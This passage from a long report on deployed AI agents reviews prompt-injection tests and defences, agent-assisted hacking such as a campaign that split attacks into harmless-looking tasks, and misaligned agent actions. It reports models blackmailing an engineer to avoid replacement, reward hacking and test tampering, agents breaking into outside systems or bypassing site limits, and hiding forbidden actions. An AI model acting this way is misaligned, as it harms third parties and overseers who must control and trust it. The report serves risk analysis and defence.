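In both competitions, attacks that beat the most resistant models usually worked on others. In the second, 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The same attack may therefore work on agents from different suppliers, so using several models protects a company less than it might expect.

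Dziemian and colleagues present their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would have to guess these things or find them out. Even so, participants succeeded against the most resistant model in 13 of 37 scenarios.

### The tests of summer 2026

Newer models resist planted text much better. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes results that are apparently Anthropic's own. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 43.9% against the weakest version of GPT-5.6.

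A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, succeeded 3.1% of the time. Allowing 15 attempts raised the success rate more than sixfold, to 20.0%. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, that rate would be 38% (1 − 0.969¹⁵). So some situations seem to be much easier to attack than others, and repeated attempts help less in the hard ones.

The evaluation firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each on the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex available on 17 July 2026. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

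| Agent | No automatic screening | With automatic screening |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Anthropic presents the zero as a success for auto mode, its automatic screening of actions, but the models had resisted nearly every attack without it. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, only two of 2,160 attempts succeeded without auto mode, so it had almost nothing to stop. The screening in Codex had a more measurable effect, blocking about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

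Even with no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence, if the attempts were independent. But the ten runs of each scenario are much alike. If we count only the 72 scenarios, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable.

The attacks may also have been weaker than those a determined attacker would use. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models in the test. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0% by adapting to them. Still, Trajectory Labs' attacks often worked against GPT-5.6 Sol.

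Willison doubts that any automatic check could catch a case in which a project's set-up instructions tell the agent to install a malicious software package. Installing packages is a normal part of programming, so the planted instruction looks like any other. He seems right about checks that read only the instruction and the command. A company could instead block packages that nobody has vetted, but this would slow work down.

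Results vary so much between tests that a single figure can't describe how safe a model is. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 3.1% of single attempts in the results Schneier quotes and in 19.03% in the Trajectory Labs test. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents and found that the developers used different tests. It also reported that attackers hijacked an Anthropic browser agent 31% of the time before its safeguards engaged. A company choosing an agent should ask for results from the same test for every candidate, preferably with the tools it plans to connect.

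### Defences and what they cost

Training a model to resist planted text, or screening its actions, lowers an attacker's chances. Willison says suppliers of screening products often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks. He considers that a failing grade in web security, where attackers just try again. Schneier thinks nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

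A second group of defences makes some attacks impossible even if the model obeys the planted text. One design, CaMeL, divides the work between two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a plan. The second reads the untrusted email but has no tools and can only return information such as an order number. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and checks where each piece of information may go. Text in the email might produce a wrong order number, but it cannot add a step that sends out other customers' addresses.

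This design makes the agent less flexible, because the first model has to write the plan before the email is read. An instruction like "Deal with this complaint" gives it little to plan with. The shop could prepare plans for refunds, replacements and late deliveries, but an employee would have to handle other complaints. Many companies may already accept this limitation, since most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had fixed the order of their agents' tasks in advance.

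Separation also doesn't protect against false information. A customer can claim the lamp cost $600, and the plan may pass that figure to the payment system, so the shop still needs to take the price from its own records and cap the refund.

Forbidding risky combinations of permissions is simpler, and a company can do it without understanding how the model works. Least privilege alone doesn't prevent these combinations, because a job may require all three of Willison's conditions. An office assistant that reads email, searches the user's files and sends messages meets all three, and people want it because it combines them. A company can split the work between two agents, one that reads outside email and one that opens private files, but the protection is lost if the first agent can pass free text to the second.

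A cheaper approach is to tag untrusted text so that the model treats it with caution. Taktile (2026) offers such tagging for agents that assess loan applications. It estimates that a lender would lose $8 million to $20 million if planted text reversed the decision on 1% of 50,000 applications a year, with an average loan of $250,000.

The 1% is a large assumption. At the 5.83% success rate in the Codex test, about one applicant in six would have to try an attack once to reverse 1% of decisions. Far fewer would need to try if they could reapply, or if a reliable method spread. Red-team results show how likely an attack is to succeed, but how many people will try is unknown.

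### When the user is the attacker

None of these defences helps if the agent's own user wants to do harm. A chat assistant can advise a criminal on tasks such as making a fraudulent email more convincing, but the criminal still has to find victims, send the messages and answer the replies. An agent can do all of that for the criminal, thousands of times.

Agents can make unprofitable crimes profitable by lowering the cost of each attempt. Suppose a scam earns $500 when it works, but it works only once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt takes a person ten minutes. A criminal paying helpers $10 an hour would spend about $1,670 on each success. If an agent makes each attempt for 20 cents and succeeds just as rarely, each success costs $200, leaving a profit of $300.

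Two studies from 2024 suggested that models were less careful as agents than in conversation. AgentHarm, which tests agents with tools on harmful tasks, and a study of browser agents by Kumar and colleagues both found that models carried out kinds of requests they would normally refuse in chat. The bank experiment by Yu and colleagues, described earlier, found a similar gap in two older models.

The gap is less clear in the 2025 competition. Participants attacking as users got agents to take prohibited actions in 4.2% of sessions and to produce prohibited content in 4.8%. The attacks therefore produced prohibited actions no more often than prohibited content, though the scenarios differed and the participants used tricks rather than just asking.

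A more basic limit of refusals is that a large crime consists of many small tasks, and a model given them one at a time may not flag any of them as harmful. Checking a website for weaknesses, for example, is routine work for a security company and also the first step of a break-in.

### An espionage campaign run largely by agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless.

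Agents then searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by value. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of this work, while people chose the targets and approved the main stages. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

The group aimed at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* says Anthropic's report claimed that at least 30 organisations were breached, but that figure is the number targeted.

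The 80% to 90% figure covers work during the attacks but not the software that directed the agents, which people had to build. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part. He estimated that the whole operation would have taken a team of about ten people without the agents. Claude also sometimes exaggerated its findings and invented passwords, so the operators had to check its results.

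Outside experts had other doubts. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no technical traces that others could use to check its claims or find the same attackers, and that the attack methods were standard. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had really accelerated. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would use an American company's closely monitored model when they could run their own, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed.

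These doubts concern how new and how independent the attack was, more than whether it happened. Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence, and its report recommends that security teams use more of it, so the company had some reason to stress the danger. But it also had to admit that a simple cover story had got past its model's safeguards. The estimate of a ten-person team is probably the most useful figure, because it describes a large saving in labour for which the attackers needed no new methods.

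The company stopped the campaign because it could see the pattern across many requests that the model had accepted individually. That defence works only when the attacker uses a supplier's service, because the supplier can't see requests to a model that a criminal has downloaded and runs on their own computers.

Later cases suggest that such attacks now require less skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In these operations, according to CyberScoop, Russian-aligned hackers spied on more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates produced hacking tools. Anthropic concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals.

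Anthropic also examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised agents to work together rather than for their technical skill. That fits Klein's account of what had been difficult in 2025.

These cases can't show how common misuse is. WDBO reports that Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel it had found and said they were not typical. The sample also leaves out everyone the company failed to catch.

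### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest theft of its kind. The FBI blamed a North Korean state hacking group, which North Korea denied. Binance's first report on the incident, as described in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), traces the attack back to June:

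1. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of a common installation program. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about his role and his colleagues.
2. In September, people posing as company executives interviewed a second engineer for a fake job. They persuaded him to download a coding assignment that infected his work computer.
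3. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers. One of the two belonged to the engineer from June, and it held a token that allowed them to install software on Binance's systems.
4. On 29 October, they used the stolen credentials to run the program that took the money.

By 3 November, Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

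The security executive Ori Segal considers the use of Binance's internal AI the only new element of the attack, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*. The tampered program, the fake recruiter, the infected file, the reused credentials and the overly broad permission to install software required no language model. Segal adds that experts usually discuss the AI hackers might bring and pay less attention to the AI a company already runs.

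Segal is probably right about most of the attack, but the one new step mattered. It took the attackers from an engineer whose computer they controlled to one who held the token they needed. They might have got there without AI, as hackers have long moved from one computer to the next inside a company. Nobody outside can judge how much the tool helped, because Binance did not specify what it was or how the attackers used it, as HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* notes. (The $9 billion is in Australian dollars.)

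The role of AI after the theft is also in dispute. The Daily Upside's *Cybersecurity Firms Prepare to Fight AI with AI After Black October* reports that the thieves laundered the money through thousands of automated transactions. The blockchain analysis firm Elliptic believes ordinary software did this, not AI agents.

There is no public evidence of prompt injection in the Binance case. The attackers controlled an employee's computer, so the tool may have accepted their requests as that employee's. If so, a defence against planted text would not have helped. The tool would have needed narrower access, so that one engineer's account could not reach another's computer, or a separate confirmation from the person whose computer it was about to open.

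Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). A record of what the old tool did, and for whom, might also have helped if someone had been checking it, because nine days passed between the tool's use and the theft.

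## When an agent acts against its user's wishes

The agent at PocketOS deleted the database by mistake, but that doesn't explain why it had looked for a way around its login problem. Some harm comes from misaligned actions, which are harmful actions a model takes, without any attacker involved, in pursuit of something neither its user nor its developer wanted.

An agent pursues a goal in this sense if it keeps working toward the same result and tries another method when one fails. It doesn't need wishes or feelings to do so.

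### Telling a misaligned action from a mistake

The main test is whether the action served an aim the user did not set. If the refund agent refunds $600 for a $60 lamp, the overpayment serves no aim. But a shop could rate the agent by the share of complaints it closes within a day, and the agent could start marking difficult complaints as resolved without answering them. That would improve its rating, though nobody at the shop wanted complaints closed unanswered.

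It also helps to ask what the agent would have done with the correct facts. The first agent would have paid $60 if it had read the price correctly. The second can already see the unanswered complaints, so better information wouldn't change what it does. Narrow permissions limit the damage in both cases, but checking the agent's facts helps only in the first.

Many real cases fall between the two. The agent pursues the aim its user set but ignores limits that the user took for granted. Someone who asks for a set of figures wants them, but not if the agent has to break into a server to get them.

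### How training can reward the wrong thing

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (often a program) scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can reward only what it checks, so if a coding task counts as solved when every test passes, a model that tampers with the tests scores as well as one that fixes the code. A chat assistant can raise its score only through what it writes, but an agent can also edit the tests, change a record or look for the grading program.

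Ordinary testing can't easily tell a model that does what people want from one that does what the grader rewards, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate them. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. If each copy then does what the grader rewards according to its own documents, the model is following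 the grader.

In one experiment, the model had made a promise to a supervisor and could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

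The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before the extra training, so it did not learn this from the documents. The documents do show that its honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests where the choice was harmless, such as between single and double quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of users and OpenAI's leadership. The results changed little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to documents of any kind.

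The result doesn't transfer directly to agents on sale. The tested versions lacked the safety training OpenAI gives its released models, and o3 is now an old model. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and they can't rule out that something in the documents favoured one side. But the finding gives companies a reason to be careful about how they check an agent's work. An agent that has learned to satisfy graders might do the same with a company's reviewers, producing work that passes review whether or not it is sound.

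### The blackmail experiments

The best-known evidence of misaligned actions comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study that placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas and let them act. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes excerpts from one of these dilemmas. An agent whose goal is to serve American interests reads and answers a company's email. It learns from the emails that the company has new priorities and plans to wipe it, and that Kyle, the employee responsible for the wipe, is having an affair.

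The agent could accept the decision, raise concerns with management or threaten to expose Kyle. Some models threatened him. One wrote that a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its goal, called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and decided that the stakes were high enough to justify it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

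In this scenario, the company's plan both conflicts with the agent's goal and threatens to replace the agent. In a separate test that Anthropic ran before releasing Opus 4, the model resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs even when it had information that its replacement would share its values, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*. So the prospect of replacement was apparently enough to lead to blackmail without a conflict over goals, when the model also had something to threaten the engineer with.

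Critics can fairly call these scenarios contrived. One set of work emails would rarely reveal both an employee's affair and his plan to delete the office software, and the writers left the agent few good ways to protect its goal. A model might well treat such a prompt as fiction. Kutasov and colleagues largely agree, and think Claude took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in science fiction often do. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

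Given this explanation, the percentages can't tell us how often office agents will blackmail people. The behaviour can still do harm, because an agent acting out a story through a real email account sends real threats. The experiments also pointed to a general gap in Claude's training, which the next part explains.

Artificial tests can overstate or understate how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study in which models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although many people would expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so such tests may be more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they will misbehave.

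### Does alignment training carry over to agents?

When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour used conversations without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether rewards had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, but concluded that the main cause was this gap in the safety training. In situations the safety training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on.

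A chat-only test would have missed the problem, as it would have in the bank experiment by Yu and colleagues. Højmark and colleagues suggest one reason a model can behave differently in chat and with tools. It may try to satisfy the user in conversation but reason about graders on tasks that resemble those in its reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's case, adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations improved behaviour in the dilemmas, even though the tools were never useful for the task.

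Kutasov and colleagues then compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4. The rates are averages over three tests, which tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI not giving in to similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with fuller ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
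| More of these | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging. In those conversations the model only advises a person who faces a dilemma, yet the training changed what the model did when it had tools and faced a dilemma itself. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered most. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's principles. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, in which the model reads documents about its intended principles before the usual alignment training. This method also reduced such behaviour substantially.

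According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test, but that record is only partly reassuring. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like those in the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Opus 4.5 and later models did not have that training, so their results are stronger evidence. However, Anthropic had published the scenario by then, and their training data may have included descriptions of it.

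In December, seven months after that research, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some methods carried over to some tests, mostly on small or medium-sized models, and warned that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat where its training rewards cheating. Anthropic has used the methods on every model since Opus 4.5, including several that later took unwanted actions on real systems. So good training can carry over from chat to agents, but a company can't assume it has done so for the job it wants done.

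### What newer agents have done

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the security company Gray Swan's tests of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra's figure comes from only 25 scenarios, so small differences mean little, but a gap of 60 points is too large for the small sample to explain. The choice of model may therefore matter as much as the safeguards around it.

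Developers have also disclosed many incidents on real systems during 2026. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Many of the incidents across the industry began in security tests, when agents asked to hack something reached systems outside the test. A few arose in more ordinary work. The table sorts four cases by the questions above, and the answers in the last column are judgements.

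| What the agent did | What the action served | Would correct facts have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form several times, expecting another confirmation page | Nothing | Almost certainly |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's computer during a hacking exercise | Completing the exercise | Perhaps |
| Claude Mythos 5 used an access token to query a state agency's paid database for free | The user's task, against the agency's limits | Probably not |
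| OpenAI agents under test tampered with records and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | A better test score | Probably not |

The Opus 4.6 case is the hardest to classify. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the agent had accidentally made the exercise impossible and tried eight times to quit, but the set-up gave it no way to. It then reached the internet, which it should not have been able to do, and attacked a computer there as if it were part of the exercise. The agent considered that the computer might belong to someone else in only 1% of the sections of its written reasoning.

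That looks like a factual mistake, but the mistaken assumption also let the agent continue. Anthropic called this kind of thing "biased reasoning." If an agent tends to settle on whichever reading of the facts lets it continue, its errors are hard to distinguish from misalignment. One easy precaution is to give agents a way to stop and report that they can't finish.

The database case is closest to office work. A researcher at Anthropic was using Mythos 5 internally when the model found that a public web page gave every visitor a token, and it used one to get data that normally costs money. In Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most such behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish the task as given.

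Anthropic considers the effects of these website incidents minimal, and nothing published suggests otherwise. The delay in finding them is more worrying. While working through example tasks on live web pages, Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide on 18 July, and Anthropic did not find it until 28 September. The police filtered the tip out as spam but called the two-month delay unacceptable. An ordinary company could easily take longer than an AI developer to notice such an action.

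These disclosures show that agents take misaligned actions outside invented scenarios. They don't give a rate, because nobody has published how many tasks the agents carried out without incident, and they can't show how common such actions are in a business that uses agents for refunds or reports.

### How far this bears on larger risks

Researchers disagree about whether such incidents are early signs of something much worse. Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and people can no longer stop them.

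Christiano argues that the cause of today's small incidents will still be there when agents are far more powerful. Training produces models that pursue high scores, and penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. The hacks so far have caused "very small-scale harms", he told reporters in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, but the same tendencies in very powerful systems could cause irreversible ones. He thinks the Hugging Face attack followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely.

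The best counterargument is that a takeover would need an aim that lasts from one task to the next, and none of these incidents shows one. In every case above, the agent was after something narrow, such as a test score or a set of data, and the aim came from a single task. Ordinary human error also played a large part, since testers had left agents connected to the internet by mistake. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable calls the label "rogue" "a dangerous way of deflecting blame" from the companies responsible. Once Anthropic understood the blackmail problem, a fairly small amount of training removed most of it. Kutasov and colleagues judged in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to be catastrophic, though stronger models have appeared since.

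Some researchers accept much of both arguments. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), considered most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

Christiano's "high risk" needn't mean that a takeover is more likely than not. He says no model can supply a number and any figure is a personal opinion. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance at about 50%, but he hopes it will be much lower because they will be more careful. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Even 15% would be an extraordinary risk in any other industry. He has since become more worried about the pace of AI.

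Today's incidents are fairly strong evidence that developers can't yet control what aims their training produces, but much weaker evidence that an agent will ever seek lasting power. It would be more alarming if agents carried an unwanted aim from one task to another, or hid it from the people checking their work. Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have already tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the UK AI Security Institute, found that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee, so such behaviour may also become harder to catch.

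## Estimating harm from a given level of deployment

Ordinary mistakes, planted instructions and misaligned actions mostly do lasting damage in the same way: an agent does something wrong that nobody can undo, and nobody stops it in time. We can estimate how often this will happen by multiplying five numbers:

serious incidents per day = organisations × actions per organisation per day × share irreversible × share of those that are wrong × share of the wrong ones not caught

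### A worked example

The 0.8% in this example is a measurement from Anthropic's study of tool calls. The other inputs are assumptions chosen to show the method.

| Input | Value | Result so far, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using agents | 1,000 | – |
| Actions per organisation per day | 10,000 | 10,000,000 actions |
| Share irreversible | 0.8% | 80,000 irreversible actions |
| Share of those that are wrong | 1 in 10,000 | 8 wrong actions |
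| Share of the wrong ones not caught | 50% | 4 incidents |

Four incidents a day is 1,460 a year, or about one and a half for each organisation.

The 0.8% share could be far off for a particular company. If all 1,000 organisations used agents like the refund agent, the share would be 40% and there would be 200 incidents a day in total. But Anthropic counted an email to a customer as irreversible, so some of these incidents would not be serious.

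### Adoption matters less than it seems

| Change | Incidents multiply by |
|---|---|
| Adoption rises from 23% to 35% | 1.5 |
| Adoption rises from 23% to 62%, the central estimate for autumn 2027 | 2.7 |
| Adoption rises from 23% to 74%, Deloitte's forecast | 3.2 |
| Each organisation's agents take ten times as many actions | 10 |
| The share of wrong actions not caught rises from 5% to 50% | 10 |

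Even if adoption rose from 23% to 100% of companies, incidents would rise only 4.3-fold. The number of actions agents take has no such limit and seems to be growing faster than adoption. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. The share of large companies scaling agents in McKinsey's survey rose by only about half in ten months.

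The effect of weaker review depends on how good the review was before. In the example, people or programs already miss half of the wrong actions, so abandoning review would only double the incidents. At a company that catches 95% of wrong actions, it would multiply them by 20.

Adoption is also the input we know best. Suppose the number of actions and the irreversible share could each be five times higher or lower than assumed, the share wrong ten times, and the share not caught twice. These ranges are guesses. If the errors are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale:

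√((ln 5)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 10)² + (ln 2)²) = 3.3, and e^3.3 ≈ 27

The total could then range from one incident a week to about 110 a day. Allowing for adoption anywhere from 40% to 80% barely changes this range. A company would therefore learn more about its risk by counting its own agents' irreversible actions for a month than by reading another adoption survey.

Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose half of the organisations each take 19,000 actions a day and miss 90% of the wrong ones, while the other half each take 1,000 and miss 10%. The averages are still 10,000 actions and 50% missed, but the total is nearly seven incidents a day instead of four. This pattern is plausible, because companies that use agents more heavily may have less time to check each action.

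### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts incidents but doesn't account for their cost. Suppose 999 incidents in 1,000 cost $500 each and the remaining one costs $5 million. The expected total cost of the year's 1,460 incidents would be about $8 million, of which the $500 incidents would account for only $730,000. But about one year in four would have no $5 million loss (e^−1.46 = 23%). An insurer that based its prices on such a year would charge less than a tenth of what it needed.

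The estimate also gives only an average, which doesn't show whether failures happen together. If the four incidents a day were independent, more than ten would occur on only about one day a year. If instead half of the year's incidents happened on a single day, after a supplier released a faulty model update, the average would still be four a day, but 730 incidents would need the same supplier's help that day.

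Many companies could be exposed to a failure like this. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that nearly all relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. They warn that outages, price changes or a decline in one model's safety could affect many products at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that shared tools can have the same effect. An attacker could also deliberately cause simultaneous failures by sending the same planted text to many companies.

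Sharing a model also has advantages. Evaluators have fewer models to test, and when a supplier fixes a fault, every customer gets the fix. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between suppliers' models, though a company that switches during an outage may not have tested the replacement. There is still too little evidence from deployed systems to quantify the risk of sharing a model.

Agents can also pass mistakes to one another. Suppose a shop's stock agent orders 1,000 lamps instead of 100. The supplier's agent accepts the order, and the shop's payment agent pays the invoice. If each wrong action causes *k* further ones on average, and *k* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *k*) times the original number. The total is twice the original number when *k* is 0.5 and ten times when *k* is 0.9. When *k* is 1 or more, the errors can keep multiplying until someone stops them.

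This was probably still uncommon between companies at the end of 2025. Only six of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied supported Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents, and all six were business products. But the risk should grow as more companies connect their agents.

Learning from accidents can reduce harm. Replit separated its test and live databases after its accident, and other companies could copy the change without having an accident of their own. If lessons like this halved the error rate every year, it would fall to a quarter of its current level in two years. If adoption rose from 23% to 74% over the same period and each organisation's agents did the same amount of work, the number of incidents would still fall by about a fifth. But companies may also relax their checks after a year without trouble.

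### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, is the obvious source of real numbers. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Only 11 were in the group covering agents and cybersecurity, and some of those involved people using AI to commit crimes. The worked example would give 368 incidents over the same three months at just 1,000 organisations.

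The example's inputs may be too pessimistic, but undercounting alone could explain a gap that large. An incident reaches the database only if someone notices it, traces it to an agent and tells outsiders, and then a journalist reports it and an editor finds the report. If each of those five stages let through half of the incidents that reached it, the database would record only 1 in 32.

The cases that reach public incident databases aren't typical. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of AI incidents involving children, points out that these databases favour sudden, alarming events and draw mostly on English-language sources, and that one product can generate many records. For example, 2,000 wrong discounts would probably never appear in the press, because they make a weaker news story than a deleted database.

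Incident counts also depend on what editors look for. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, more than the total for agents and cybersecurity, because Atherton had searched for local reports there. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

Trends in incident counts are also an unreliable guide to harm. TIME reports that recorded incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, partly because the media paid more attention to AI.

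Lists based on developers' disclosures have a different bias, since a company that publishes more will have more cases on them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's recent safety documents and three from an OpenAI blog post, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies never reported or never caught.

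Even the number of known incidents depends on the definition. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) identifies 695 agent incidents in two public databases. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source for *The Agent Incident Registry* and had 487 records after merging duplicates. Their registry is more useful for judging risk because it separates actual harm from demonstrations that harm was possible.

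| How the event became public | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness reported to the supplier | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

More than half of the records are therefore warnings about what could happen. Some of the rest concern machines such as self-driving vehicles, or cases where a person acted on an AI's output. Leaving those out, Kumar and colleagues found 81 cases in which an agent built on generative AI took a harmful action itself. They classed 34 of the 81 as having no attacker. Companies that test their agents only against attacks would miss that kind of failure. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely used test, involve an attacker.

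The registry's data can also mislead, because the records for each level of autonomy come from a different mix of sources. Actual harm occurred in 8% of the records for AI assistants and 54% of those for fully autonomous agents, but most of the assistant records are weaknesses that researchers found and reported before anyone suffered harm. When Kumar and colleagues used the full registry and gave each level of autonomy the same mix of sources, the shares ranged from 34% to 45% with no clear trend. These records therefore can't establish whether autonomy increases harm, though it may well do so.

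None of these collections has the data needed to use the formula, because none records how many actions agents took without incident. Kumar and colleagues also had too little information to analyse financial losses or whether damage was reversible. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources did not report whether a safeguard had worked.

### What companies report about themselves

Surveys can capture incidents that never make the news, but their percentages don't necessarily show how often failures happen. In VentureBeat's August survey, for example, 61% had seen a tested agent or similar feature fail in front of customers, but a company with one failure counted the same as a company with a thousand.

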